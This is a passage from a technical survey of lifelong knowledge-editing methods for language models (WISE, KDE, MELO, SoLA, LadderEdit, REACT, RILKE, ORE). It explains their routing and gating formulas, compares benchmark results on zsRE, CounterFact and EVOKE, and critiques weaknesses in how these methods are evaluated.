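A more important limitation is that zsRE's locality questions are easy. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues measured a word overlap of 0.08 between these questions and the edit prompt, against 0.32 for true rewordings. In CounterFact, the two figures are nearly equal, at 0.29 and 0.31. HoReN was not tested on CounterFact, but it was tested on WikiBigEdit, whose locality questions share subjects and related relations with the edits. After 1,000 edits there, HoReN's generalization was 75.3%. Its locality was 65.4%, meaning it disturbed about a third of what it should have left unchanged, while AlphaEdit's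 locality was only 19.4%.

Both codebooks also slow the model down. On Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 edits, a query took about 100 milliseconds with GRACE or HoReN, compared with 30 for AlphaEdit, which needs no lookup. HoReN's stored values add about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits, and its keys roughly double that.

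## WISE: a second copy of a layer, chosen by how strongly it reacts

WISE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies one weight matrix and trains all the edits into the copy. It then runs each query through either the copy or the original, depending on how much their outputs differ. GRACE and HoReN instead store a hidden state for every edit and search for a match when a query arrives.

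WISE is meant to combine the generalization of weight editors with the locality of GRACE. It trains its edits into weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and uses a gate to keep them from affecting unrelated inputs.

### The activation score and the threshold

WISE copies $W$, the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, by default layer 27 in Llama 2. The copy $W'$ starts out identical to the original. If $a(x)$ is the vector of coefficients inside the MLP layer for a query $x$, the activation score is the length of the difference between the two outputs:

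$$\Delta_{\text{act}}(x) = \|(W' - W)\,a(x)\|_2$$

This is how much the copy would change the layer's output for the query. If the change is too small, WISE discards it entirely and uses the original layer's output.

Fine-tuning the copy on an edit could raise the score for unrelated queries too. WISE therefore adds a routing loss to the usual loss on the new answer. It compares the edit prompt $x_e$ with an unrelated prompt $x_i$:

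$$L_a = \max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{act}}(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0,\ \beta - \Delta_{\text{act}}(x_e)) + \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (\Delta_{\text{act}}(x_e) - \Delta_{\text{act}}(x_i))\big)$$

With the default values $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$, the loss pushes unrelated prompts below 5 and edits above 20. The last term penalizes any gap between them smaller than 10. Once the other two terms reach zero, the gap is at least 15, so this term only matters before then.

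WISE records the score of each edit and keeps the lowest one as a threshold $\epsilon$. A query that scores above $\epsilon$ goes through the copy. Any other query goes through the original matrix, so the model's output is exactly what it was before editing.

### One routing decision with numbers

Suppose that the MLP layer has two coefficients and two outputs, and that training has produced

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 0 \\ 8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' - W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

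The lowest score of any edit so far is 20. With invented coefficients, four questions give these results:

| Question | Coefficients | Original output | Copy's output | Score | Matrix used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James's team (the edit) | (2.2, 0) | (2.2, 0) | (15.4, 17.6) | 22.0 | Copy |
| The same question, reworded | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (14, 17) | 20.4 | Copy |
| Stephen Curry's team | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (10.5, 14) | 15.8 | Original |
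| Napoleon's birthplace | (0.3, 1) | (0.3, 1) | (2.1, 4.4) | 3.8 | Original |

For the rewording, the outputs differ by $(12, 16.5)$, which has length $\sqrt{12^2 + 16.5^2} \approx 20.4$. This is just above the threshold, so the model uses the copy.

The threshold can fall but never rise. If a later edit scored only 15, the threshold would drop to 15 and the question about Curry would go through the copy from then on. Questions about early edits may stop going through the copy, because later training changes it and could push their scores below the threshold.

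On zsRE, Wang and colleagues found that almost all unrelated questions scored below 10, while edits and their rewordings scored high enough to go to the copy. Adding the routing loss raised locality after 1,000 edits from 72% to 100% but lowered reliability from 84% to 77%.

### Splitting the edits into shards

If WISE trained every edit into the same weights, later edits could overwrite earlier ones. It therefore divides the edits into $k$ groups, called shards, and gives each shard its own copy of the matrix. A random mask $M_i$ lets shard $i$ change only a fraction $\rho$ of the weights:

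$$W'_i \leftarrow W'_i - \eta\,(M_i \odot g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. By default, WISE uses two shards, each able to change 20% of the weights. On average, the two masks share $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of the weights.

WISE then merges the copies with Ties-Merge, an existing method for combining fine-tuned models. Ties-Merge discards the smallest changes, chooses one sign for each weight, and averages only the changes that have that sign. If one shard raised a weight by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.1, plain averaging would raise it by 0.1, but Ties-Merge would raise it by 0.3. In a test with 100 edits split across two shards, reliability was 85% with Ties-Merge and 63% with plain averaging.

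Some overlap between shards seems to help. With five shards and 1,000 edits, reliability was 64% when the masks had no weights in common and 73% when they overlapped at random. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors for the merge. The merged copy adds 0.64% to the model's parameters and about 3% to the time per query, regardless of the number of edits.

A variant called WISE-Retrieve keeps several copies and uses the one that reacts most strongly. After 3,000 edits it chose the right copy only about 60% of the time. Choosing correctly every time would have raised the average of the three standard scores from 73% to 82%. Training each new copy not to react to a sample of earlier edits raised the share of correct choices to nearly 88%.

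### The original results

These are the 2024 results for Llama 2 on zsRE. The cells show reliability, generalization and locality, in per cent:

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85 / 80 / 99 | 64 / 62 / 75 | 23 / 22 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 84 / 81 / 99 | 75 / 72 / 97 | 76 / 68 / 85 | 69 / 65 / 62 |
| WISE | 98 / 92 / 100 | 94 / 88 / 100 | 90 / 81 / 100 | 77 / 72 / 100 |

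WISE also did well at correcting false sentences in biographies. After 600 corrections to Llama 2, perplexity on the corrected text was 3.1 for WISE, 9.3 for GRACE and 13.5 for MEMIT, which made all the corrections in one batch.

The perfect locality is probably due in part to zsRE's easy unrelated questions, and perhaps also to the edits that WISE failed to apply. The unrelated questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of ordinary search queries such as who gets the golden boot in a tie.

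The reliability scores may also be too high. Wang and colleagues list some of WISE's wrong outputs, including "Dutchian" where the answer should be "Persian" and "English English" for "American English". Teacher forcing would produce such hybrids. If the model first predicts "Dutch" but the evaluator supplies "Pers" in its place, the model then continues with "ian" and is scored as partly correct. It would probably score lower if it had to generate the whole answer itself.

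### Knowledge Decoupling Editing: protecting earlier edits

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, found that after WISE had made 3,000 edits, reliability on its first 50 had fallen by 36% and generalization by 33%. Their editor, Knowledge Decoupling Editing (KDE), keeps WISE's copied matrix and activation score but drops the shards. It protects earlier edits by restricting the direction of later ones.

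The restriction works because fine-tuning on an edit changes the copy only along the coefficients $a$ of that edit's prompt. After each edit, KDE finds the main directions of those coefficients and stores them as the columns of a matrix $C$. It then removes these directions from the gradient $G$ of the next edit:

$$G \leftarrow G - G\,CC^\top$$

The new change is orthogonal to every stored direction, so it has almost no effect on the copy's output for earlier edits. AlphaEdit uses a similar projection to protect facts sampled from Wikipedia.

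KDE stored an average of nine new directions per edit over 1,000 edits to Llama 2, using about 9,000 of the 11,008 available. Few directions can remain by 5,000 edits, which may partly explain why reliability declines.

KDE switches between the two matrices by the same rule as WISE. (The published formula has the two cases reversed, but the accompanying text is clear.) Its routing loss is WISE's without the last term. Xu, Lan and colleagues found that over long sequences this loss interferes with learning the edits. Using it for all 2,000 edits gave 70% reliability and 79% locality, while using it only for the early edits gave 93% and 89%. KDE therefore trains in two stages, first with the loss and then without it.

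The full comparison used zsRE and Llama 2 (reliability, generalization and locality, in per cent):

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 77 / 72 / 100 | 66 / 63 / 100 | 58 / 56 / 100 | 54 / 53 / 100 |
| KDE | 95 / 86 / 94 | 93 / 81 / 89 | 89 / 77 / 87 | 81 / 71 / 85 |

KDE retains far more of its edits than WISE, but after 5,000 edits it changes 15% of its answers to unrelated questions, where WISE changed none. With 1,000 edits, removing the projection lowered reliability from 95% to 75%, and removing the switch lowered locality from 94% to 76%. KDE is also slow, taking about six and a half hours to make 1,000 edits.

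#### The "Smithan River" example

Xu, Lan and colleagues illustrate interference between edits with two consecutive zsRE records:

- "Which is the body of water by Smith Mountain Dam?", with the new answer Swan River.
- "By which body of water is Smith Mountain Dam located?", with the new answer Smith River.

After both edits, the model answered the "Swan River" question again. With earlier editors it output "Smithan River", a blend of the two answers, but with KDE it still output "Swan River".

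The example is weaker than it seems, because the two records contain the same question with different answers. An editor that generalized well would replace the earlier edit with the later one, and the model would answer "Smith River" to both. By that standard, KDE's output is a failure to generalize. The blend may also be another product of teacher forcing. A model that would answer "Smith River" on its own would start with "Smith". If the evaluator then supplied "Sw", the model would continue with "an" and "River". The two edits do conflict, but the model might never write "Smithan River" by itself.

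### MELO: an index of small adapters

Other editors store each edit, or each batch of edits, in a separate module. The usual module is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each batch of edits its own block, usually two columns of $B$ and two rows of $A$. Training a new batch leaves all earlier blocks unchanged, so the remaining problem is to find the right block for a query.

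MELO does this with an index of clusters. Each cluster has an answer, a radius, and the hidden states of the edits that share that answer. The centre of the cluster is the average of those hidden states. For a new query, MELO takes these steps:

1. It takes the query's last hidden state at one layer and finds the nearest cluster centre.
2. If the query lies outside that cluster's radius, the model uses its original weights.
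3. Otherwise, MELO finds the nearest stored hidden state in the cluster and switches on the corresponding block.

MELO's clusters grow and shrink much like GRACE's balls. When a new edit conflicts with a cluster, MELO shrinks the cluster and deletes any edits left outside it.

MELO is fast because 100 edits can share one block. On a 60-million-parameter T5 model, it made 2,464 edits per minute, compared with 48 for GRACE, and 1,000 edits added 0.12 million parameters instead of 0.51 million. Its F1 scores on zsRE were also slightly higher, at 98% on the edits, 97% on held-out rewordings and 72% on unrelated questions, compared with 96%, 94% and 69% for GRACE. As in GRACE's own test, the edits included other rewordings of the same questions.

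### SoLA: edits that can be removed

MELO's cluster centres move as edits arrive. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the centres were updated on the US Supreme Court documents. With more frequent updates, more queries retrieved an adapter other than the one that had learned the edit, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited documents.

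The editor SoLA gives each edit its own rank-4 adapter and key, without using clusters. The key is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and SoLA freezes both the adapter and the key after training. The first edited layer finds the key nearest to the query. If the distance is below 0.01, that layer and all later edited layers use the corresponding adapter. Otherwise, they use the original weights.

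Deleting a key in SoLA removes its edit. One edit changed the T5 model's answer to "What constellation has Nu Cancri?" from Hydra to Cancer, and after Luo and colleagues deleted the key, the model answered Hydra again. They show four such deletions and one edit they kept, whose answer stayed the same. Their claim that SoLA is the first editor with reversible edits goes too far, because deleting an edit from SERAC's list should also reverse it. WISE's edits can also be reversed, but only all at once, by discarding the copy.

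SoLA's improvement over MELO is small. The main results table appears to have two column headings swapped, since MELO's known scores are under the wrong ones. With the headings corrected, SoLA scores 95% on edited court documents and 97% on the others, compared with 92% and 96% for MELO. On zsRE, SoLA is ahead by one point on both measures. In the biography task, it does worse than MELO on sentences that were already correct, with a perplexity of 7.4 against 2.7.

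The results table also has no separate score for rewordings, an important omission when the router's threshold is only 0.01. MELO's starting radii range from 1 to 75, depending on the model. If SoLA measures distance in the same way, a rewording would switch on the edit's adapter only if its hidden state were almost the same as the edit's. Luo and colleagues plot five questions close to their rewordings, but don't show that each question is within 0.01 of its rewording.

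### LadderEdit: when the evaluator finds the edit

In *LadderEdit*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study how much storage it takes to keep a separate adapter for every edit. Their method trains a rank-8 adapter for each edit, then stores the lowest-rank version that still passes checks of reliability, generalization and locality. A rank-1 version was enough for about 80% of edits. For 10,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this reduced storage from 100.9 to 19.4 gigabytes.

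Yu, Qiu and colleagues compare LadderEdit with WISE, MELO and other editors, but the editors did not all do the same task. WISE and MELO used their own routers to decide what to apply. For LadderEdit and the uncompressed adapters, the evaluator linked each test question to the edit it came from and loaded the right adapter. The researchers state this and describe their test as one of storage, not selection, but a reader comparing the rows of the table could easily miss the difference.

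They also tested LadderEdit with three retrievers that had to find the adapter themselves. The scores below are for 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, in per cent:

| Editor | What selects the stored edit | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Its own codebook | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| WISE | Its own router | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| MELO | Its own index | 66 | 59 | 92 |
| Uncompressed adapters | The evaluator | 95 | 91 | 100 |
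| LadderEdit | The evaluator | 95 | 91 | 100 |
| LadderEdit | Contriever-style retriever, trained on edit prompts | 90 | 86 | 99 |
| LadderEdit | E5-large, also trained | 88 | 85 | 99 |
| LadderEdit | MPNet, with no retrieval training | 85 | 81 | 98 |

LadderEdit's reliability drops by 5 to 10 points when it has to find the edit itself. It still leads WISE and MELO comfortably, so its advantage in this test does not come only from being given the edit.

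With this help, a sequence of 1,000 edits amounts to 1,000 single edits, each scored separately, because the model has only one adapter loaded at a time and the other 999 cannot interfere with it. The same is true of the headline result on WikiBigEdit with Qwen2.5-7B. After 50,000 edits, LadderEdit had 75% reliability, 84% generalization and 98% locality, while WISE had 43%, 41% and 100%. The retrievers chose among only 1,000 edits, and choosing among 50,000 would probably be harder.

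WISE's own scores in these tests do include selection, and its perfect locality depends on the dataset. On CounterFact, where the neighbourhood prompts resemble the edits, WISE with Llama 3 had 83% locality and 55% reliability after 1,000 edits, and 77% locality and 45% reliability after 2,000.

Even the retriever rows don't test whether a system can decide if an edit applies at all, because the retriever always returns one adapter. Locality stays high because a small adapter trained on one fact rarely changes the answer to an unrelated zsRE question. A question about another fact with the same subject would be a harder test.

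## REACT: shifting hidden states only when a classifier approves

REACT is an editor that adds a vector to the model's hidden states when a trained classifier finds that the edit is relevant. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed it to address a form of overfitting that zsRE's unrelated questions cannot detect. In their example, an edit moves the basketball player Luka Dončić from the Dallas Mavericks to the Los Angeles Lakers, and a user then asks who Dončić plays with. The edited model should name teammates such as Austin Reaves or LeBron James, but an overfitted model answers "Lakers".

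### Overfitting and the EVOKE benchmark

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call this failure editing overfit. An overfitted model gives the new answer a high probability on questions that involve the edited subject or relation but have a different correct answer. They blame the training loss that most editors share, which rewards one answer to one prompt. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue more generally that any number of models fit the edit prompt equally well but differ on every other prompt, so the edit alone can't determine which one an editor will produce. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (2025) instead looks for the cause in the individual tokens of the new fact.

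Zhang and colleagues built EVOKE to measure the problem. Two of its tasks repeat the usual tests of reliability and generalization. The other four ask questions to which the new answer is always wrong. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, they look like this:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Jobs's college |
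| Prefix distraction | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |
| Subject specificity | When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 |
| Relation specificity | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |

Three of EVOKE's scores are average probabilities: of the correct answer (CAP), of the answer before the edit (OAP) and of the new answer $o^*$ (DP, for direct probability). The other two are shares of questions $q$:

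$$\text{EOS} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}\{P(\text{correct} \mid q) > P(o^* \mid q)\}, \qquad \text{AMS} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}\{P(\text{correct} \mid q) > P(\text{old} \mid q)\}$$

A high editing overfit score (EOS) means little overfitting, despite the name. The answer modify score (AMS) shows whether the old answer still interferes.

The results for GPT-J show where the damage occurs. Each cell gives the probability of the new answer, then EOS, in per cent:

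| Editor | Prefix distraction | Multi-hop | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 / 64.8 | 0.3 / 94.2 | 0.6 / 80.4 | 0.3 / 84.3 |
| ROME | 26.1 / 32.6 | 41.0 / 34.9 | 54.2 / 6.8 | 2.5 / 79.6 |
| MEMIT | 18.3 / 39.3 | 25.8 / 50.5 | 33.5 / 17.7 | 1.0 / 82.1 |
| ROME with LTI | 8.9 / 49.7 | 11.1 / 69.8 | 10.2 / 28.4 | 0.7 / 81.9 |

ROME and MEMIT, whose keys come from the subject's name, hardly affect other subjects. However, the edited model often gives the new answer to other questions about the same subject. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't detect this because they test only relation specificity (whether answers about other subjects stay the same). LTI, an add-on from the same paper, trains the edited model to use the new fact as an unedited model uses a fact in its prompt. It reduces overfitting considerably, but subject specificity (whether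 other answers about the same subject stay the same) remains poor.

Newer models behave the same way on this test. Ye and colleagues edited Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with MEMIT, then asked about another fact with the same subject. The models preferred the new answer in 70% to 75% of cases. Changing a few of MEMIT's settings worked better than LTI. But when they used recent edited models as ordinary chatbots, the models edited with classical methods often handled complex questions fluently. EVOKE scores the probability of a fixed continuation, so it may overstate how often a chat user would see the failure.

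### How REACT computes the shift

REACT leaves the model's weights unchanged and computes a separate shift for each edit:

1. It collects 512 pairs of short statements that differ in one name. For an edit that changes the creator of the Apple A5 chip from Apple to Google, one statement presents the chip as proof of Apple's dedication to innovation. The other is identical except that it names Google.
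2. It runs all the statements through the model and saves their hidden states at every layer.
3. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. This condenses the 512 pairs at each layer into one pair, $h_+$ and $h_-$.
4. A learned linear map turns that pair into the shift vector:

$$r = W\,[h_+;\,h_-] + b$$

5. When the model answers a query, REACT adds the vector to the hidden state $h$ at each layer where the classifier $\Phi$ allows it:

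$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h^\top r)\,r & \text{if } \Phi(h) > 0.5 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scalar $\alpha$ is also learned. Training combines the usual loss on the new answer with a penalty, weighted at 0.1, for changing the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Zhong and colleagues trained REACT once, on CounterFact's training records, and then applied it to new edits and other datasets.

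They call $r$ a "belief shift", but the sign in the formula complicates this description. Multiplying both sides by $r$ gives

$$h'^\top r = h^\top r + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h^\top r)\,\|r\|^2$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the update pushes each hidden state further to whichever side it is already on. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the hidden state $(0.5, 1)$ moves to $(2.5, 1)$, while $(-0.5, 1)$ moves to $(-2.5, 1)$, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 5. A prompt and its rewording could in principle receive opposite shifts in the same way. Reversing $r$ leaves the update unchanged. This is convenient because principal components have no natural sign, but it means that the formula alone does not determine whether a shift goes from Apple to Google or from Google to Apple. The learned map has to arrange the vectors so that the relevant hidden states start on the correct side.

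For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, REACT has 1.04 billion trained parameters, about 13% of the model's size, despite its description as "a small set of steering parameters". Each edit also appears to need its own 1,024 statements.

### What the classifier learns

The classifier compares two hidden states at each layer. The first, $h_p$, comes from a prompt that announces the edit and then asks the question. The second, $h_u$, comes from the question alone. Two learned matrices project them, and the classifier takes the cosine similarity of the results:

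$$\gamma = \frac{(W_Q h_p)\cdot(W_U h_u)}{\|W_Q h_p\|\,\|W_U h_u\| + \epsilon}, \qquad \Phi(h_p, h_u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\Delta h = h_p - h_u$, the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 gives these two losses, averaged over layers:

$$L_{\text{edit}} = \|(1-\gamma)\,\Delta h\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{loc}} = \|\gamma\,\Delta h\|^2$$

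The hidden states come from a frozen model, so training can change only $\gamma$. The first loss pushes $\gamma$ towards 1, and the second pushes it towards 0. The accompanying text instead says that the first loss encourages a large $\Delta h$ when $\gamma$ is high, and that the second penalizes a large $\Delta h$ when $\gamma$ is low. Neither formula does this. Training reduces both losses, and both are squared lengths, so neither can reward a large difference.

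This would produce a sensible gate if the first loss used only questions that the edit should affect and the second used only unrelated questions. The paper doesn't specify which questions each loss uses. If both losses applied to every question, the total at each layer would be

$$\|\Delta h\|^2\,\big[(1-\gamma)^2 + 0.1\,\gamma^2\big]$$

using the published weights of 1 and 0.1. This is smallest at $\gamma = 1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, so the classifier would learn to approve everything.

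In their May 2025 preprint, Zhong and colleagues had the two formulas reversed but gave the same explanation. Those formulas would train the gate to close on the questions it should open for. The published version seems to correct the mistake, but its explanation of the second loss still fits only the old formula.

It is also unclear what the classifier takes as input. The update formula uses $\Phi(h)$, with one hidden state, and describes it as a probability, but the definition uses $\Phi(h_p, h_u)$, with two, and returns only 0 or 1. The natural reading is that REACT compares the user's query with the stored edit. In the printed example, however, both hidden states come from the same question, with and without the announcement. If the question is unrelated to the edit, the announcement might barely change the hidden state, so the similarity would be high even though the edit shouldn't be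 applied. The learned projections could prevent this, but the paper doesn't show whether they do.

### Results on CounterFact and MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues tested two models. The cells show reliability, generalization and locality on CounterFact, then portability on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions, all in per cent:

| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 / 99.8 / 0.5 / 38.4 | 100 / 98.5 / 1.1 / 46.3 |
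| MEND | 97.6 / 59.5 / 98.2 / 45.4 | 93.7 / 15.8 / 85.3 / 48.4 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 / 52.3 / 94.7 / 27.6 | 99.8 / 38.0 / 95.1 / 21.4 |
| ROME with LTI | 98.3 / 48.3 / 94.0 / 24.5 | 83.2 / 42.1 / 83.4 / 19.8 |
| MELO | 82.3 / 35.0 / 41.1 / 21.5 | 69.0 / 8.2 / 87.3 / 17.5 |
| GRACE | 100 / 1.0 / 100 / 18.2 | 100 / 0.9 / 100 / 17.4 |
| WISE | 100 / 95.7 / 99.6 / 36.8 | 72.5 / 68.7 / 100 / 39.2 |
| REACT | 95.6 / 82.2 / 100 / 49.7 | 93.6 / 83.3 / 100 / 49.2 |

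None of REACT's three standard scores is weak, and it has the highest portability on both models. But the paper's claim that REACT beats the next-best editor by at least 20 points on average is wrong. On Llama, WISE averages 83.0%, against REACT's 81.9%, and on Qwen, REACT leads WISE by 11 points. The paper also reports two different figures for REACT's generalization on Qwen, 66.0% in a chart and 83.3% in the table.

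The portability scores need some caution too. In the one MQuAKE example Zhong and colleagues print, Steve Jobs replaces Satya Nadella as Microsoft's chief executive, but the answer listed as correct for the follow-up question is still Nadella. The error is presumably in the example, not the scoring.

### Results on EVOKE

On EVOKE, REACT rarely gives the new answer where it doesn't belong. The cells show the probability of the new answer, then EOS, for Llama 3.1:

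| Editor | Prefix distraction | Multi-hop | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.8 / 0.0 | 99.1 / 0.1 | 89.6 / 0.0 | 99.8 / 0.0 |
| MEND | 27.5 / 51.1 | 6.6 / 87.4 | 68.0 / 37.1 | 1.1 / 51.1 |
| MEMIT | 36.7 / 26.0 | 20.6 / 75.1 | 60.3 / 21.4 | 5.1 / 89.8 |
| MELO | 2.6 / 52.8 | 0.6 / 64.0 | 15.9 / 91.1 | 0.5 / 56.5 |
| GRACE | 6.6 / 69.2 | 1.0 / 93.3 | 13.4 / 93.0 | 0.7 / 88.8 |
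| WISE | 71.0 / 5.3 | 30.4 / 70.0 | 61.1 / 14.4 | 45.0 / 12.6 |
| REACT | 5.4 / 74.3 | 1.0 / 92.3 | 0.0 / 98.2 | 0.2 / 92.2 |

The WISE row is hard to reconcile with its 99.6% locality on CounterFact, since the relation-specificity task uses the same kind of question. The two runs probably used different settings.

GRACE does well here largely because it almost never applies an edit to a reworded prompt. Its scores are probably close to the unedited model's, which makes it a useful reference for REACT. On questions about other facts with the same subject, the correct answer has a probability of 56.1% with GRACE and only 30.0% with REACT. If REACT's gate had stayed closed on these questions, its figure would match the unedited model's, so the gate evidently opens on many of them. EOS doesn't capture this loss because it only compares the correct answer with the new one. REACT avoids answering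 "Lakers" to a question about Dončić's birthplace, but it may still make the right answer less likely.

The multi-hop results follow a similar pattern. REACT lowers the probability of the old answer to 5.1%, compared with 36.5% for GRACE, but the correct answer has a probability of 30.9%, slightly below GRACE's 32.8% and well below MEMIT's 42.4%. Zhong and colleagues present this as deliberate caution, but it could equally mean that REACT suppresses the old answer better than it helps the model reason from the new fact.

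### What the ablations reveal about the gate

Zhong and colleagues also varied the parts of REACT on Llama 3.1 (all figures in per cent):

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REACT | 95.6 | 82.2 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 256 pairs instead of 512 | 93.1 | 63.6 | 100 | 28.7 |
| Randomly selected pairs instead of PCA | 33.1 | 10.0 | 44.6 | 7.5 |
| Less detailed instructions for writing the statements | 56.2 | 31.3 | 52.3 | 29.7 |
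| One learned vector instead of $r$ | 95.9 | 27.3 | 87.7 | 23.3 |
| Middle layers only | 68.5 | 35.3 | 69.2 | 37.2 |
| Cut-off of 0.3 | 95.4 | 77.5 | 67.7 | 43.2 |
| Cut-off of 0.7 | 94.8 | 70.2 | 78.1 | 40.2 |

The contrasting statements clearly matter for generalization. More than 512 pairs might help further, but 1,024 exhausted the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

More surprisingly, locality fell to 87.7% when a single learned vector replaced $r$, even though the gate was the same. The choice of vector should not affect prompts that the gate rejects. On EVOKE's relation-specificity task, the same change raised the probability of the new answer from 0.2% to 86.2%, so the gate must have been open on most of those questions. REACT's high locality probably depends on shift vectors that do little harm on unrelated prompts, which its locality penalty trains them to do.

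The cut-off results are also odd. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 can only make the classifier approve fewer shifts, but locality fell from 100% to 78.1%. Retraining the system for each cut-off could explain the drop, but Zhong and colleagues don't mention doing so. The ablations support the use of contrasting pairs but give little evidence that the classifier separates relevant from irrelevant queries.

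### RILKE: routing for long answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, also change hidden states, but for edits whose answers are whole paragraphs. Their editor, RILKE, trains a small module for each edit, usually at a middle layer. The module uses a form introduced by ReFT, a method for fine-tuning hidden states instead of weights:

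$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Ah + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ has four orthonormal rows, so it picks out a four-dimensional part of the hidden state. The module replaces that part with the learned values $Ah + b$ and leaves the rest unchanged. During training, RILKE also adds small random noise to the hidden state and penalizes any resulting change in the output. This helps the edit work on rewordings of the prompt, whose hidden states differ slightly from the original's.

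RILKE's gate is simpler than REACT's and needs no training. RILKE stores the last token's hidden state for each edited prompt. For a new query, it finds the stored state with the highest cosine similarity and applies the matching module if the similarity exceeds 0.9.

After RILKE made 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 using UnKE, a dataset of free-text answers, the similarity between the model's output and the intended text was 1.00 for the original questions and 0.96 for rewordings, compared with 0.68 and 0.67 for WISE and 0.81 and 0.52 for GRACE. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.3% to 62.2%. After 3,000 zsRE edits, RILKE had 99% reliability, 71% generalization and 94% locality, while WISE had 62%, 60% and 100%.

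Similar edits can share a module, which cuts storage for 1,000 edits from 96 to 29 megabytes but lowers the similarity score for rewordings to 0.90. Sharing works best when the edits arrive together. In a test on ten groups of related edits, training on one edit at a time reduced the score on the original questions from 1.00 to 0.74.

Liu, Chen and colleagues report that the router sent over 93% of rewordings to the right module and rejected over 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions. But exam questions are easy to tell apart from UnKE's biographical ones. In their harder example, a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion and one about William Watson's in medicine have a similarity of 0.93. This is lower than the 0.98 for a true rewording but above the cut-off of 0.9, so RILKE would apply the edit about Bae to the question about Watson if that question had no stored edit of its own.

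Finding the right edit also gets harder as the memory grows. With 15,000 zsRE edits, the router's first choice was correct only 51% of the time, about as often as that of a retrieval system with an extra ranking step (48%). Some errors come from single words. For example, the router sent the question "What does the evidence suggest about Žarko Petan's profession?" to a group of questions about evidence instead of one about careers.

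### Orthogonal Representation Editing: a gate on the subject's tokens

*Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) addresses interference between edits of the same form. When Yu, Lu and colleagues edited 100 unrelated facts with MEMIT, 86% of the edits succeeded. When all 100 edits followed the pattern "The capital of [Country] is [City]", the success rate fell to 71% in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% in a mixture of the two.

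Their editor, ORE, collects hidden states from 2,000 other prompts of similar form and uses PCA to find the four main directions they share, which become the columns of $U$. It then removes these directions from the desired change $\Delta$:

$$\Delta_{\text{orth}} = \Delta - UU^\top\Delta$$

This is only a training target, so the change that ORE learns is approximately orthogonal to the shared directions. The write comes from a small network $v(h)$, and a second network produces a gating score $s$ between 0 and 1:

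$$h' = h + g\,v(h), \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A yes-or-no gate is hard to train because a small change in $s$ usually doesn't change $g$, so the gradient is zero. ORE therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the model's output with the hard value of $g$ but passes the gradient back to $s$ as if there were no threshold. ORE also trains the gate directly, with a target of 1 on the tokens of an edited subject's name and 0 on all other tokens.

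These are the results for batches of edits to Llama 3 8B (reliability, generalization and locality, in per cent):

| Editor | zsRE, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 5,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1 / 84.2 / 32.1 | 94.6 / 69.6 / 88.3 | 96.4 / 76.8 / 86.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.4 / 83.9 / 32.0 | 98.9 / 92.9 / 67.3 | 94.1 / 75.2 / 84.7 |
| ORE | 94.2 / 89.0 / 29.9 | 98.7 / 92.2 / 83.1 | 97.8 / 96.8 / 76.6 |

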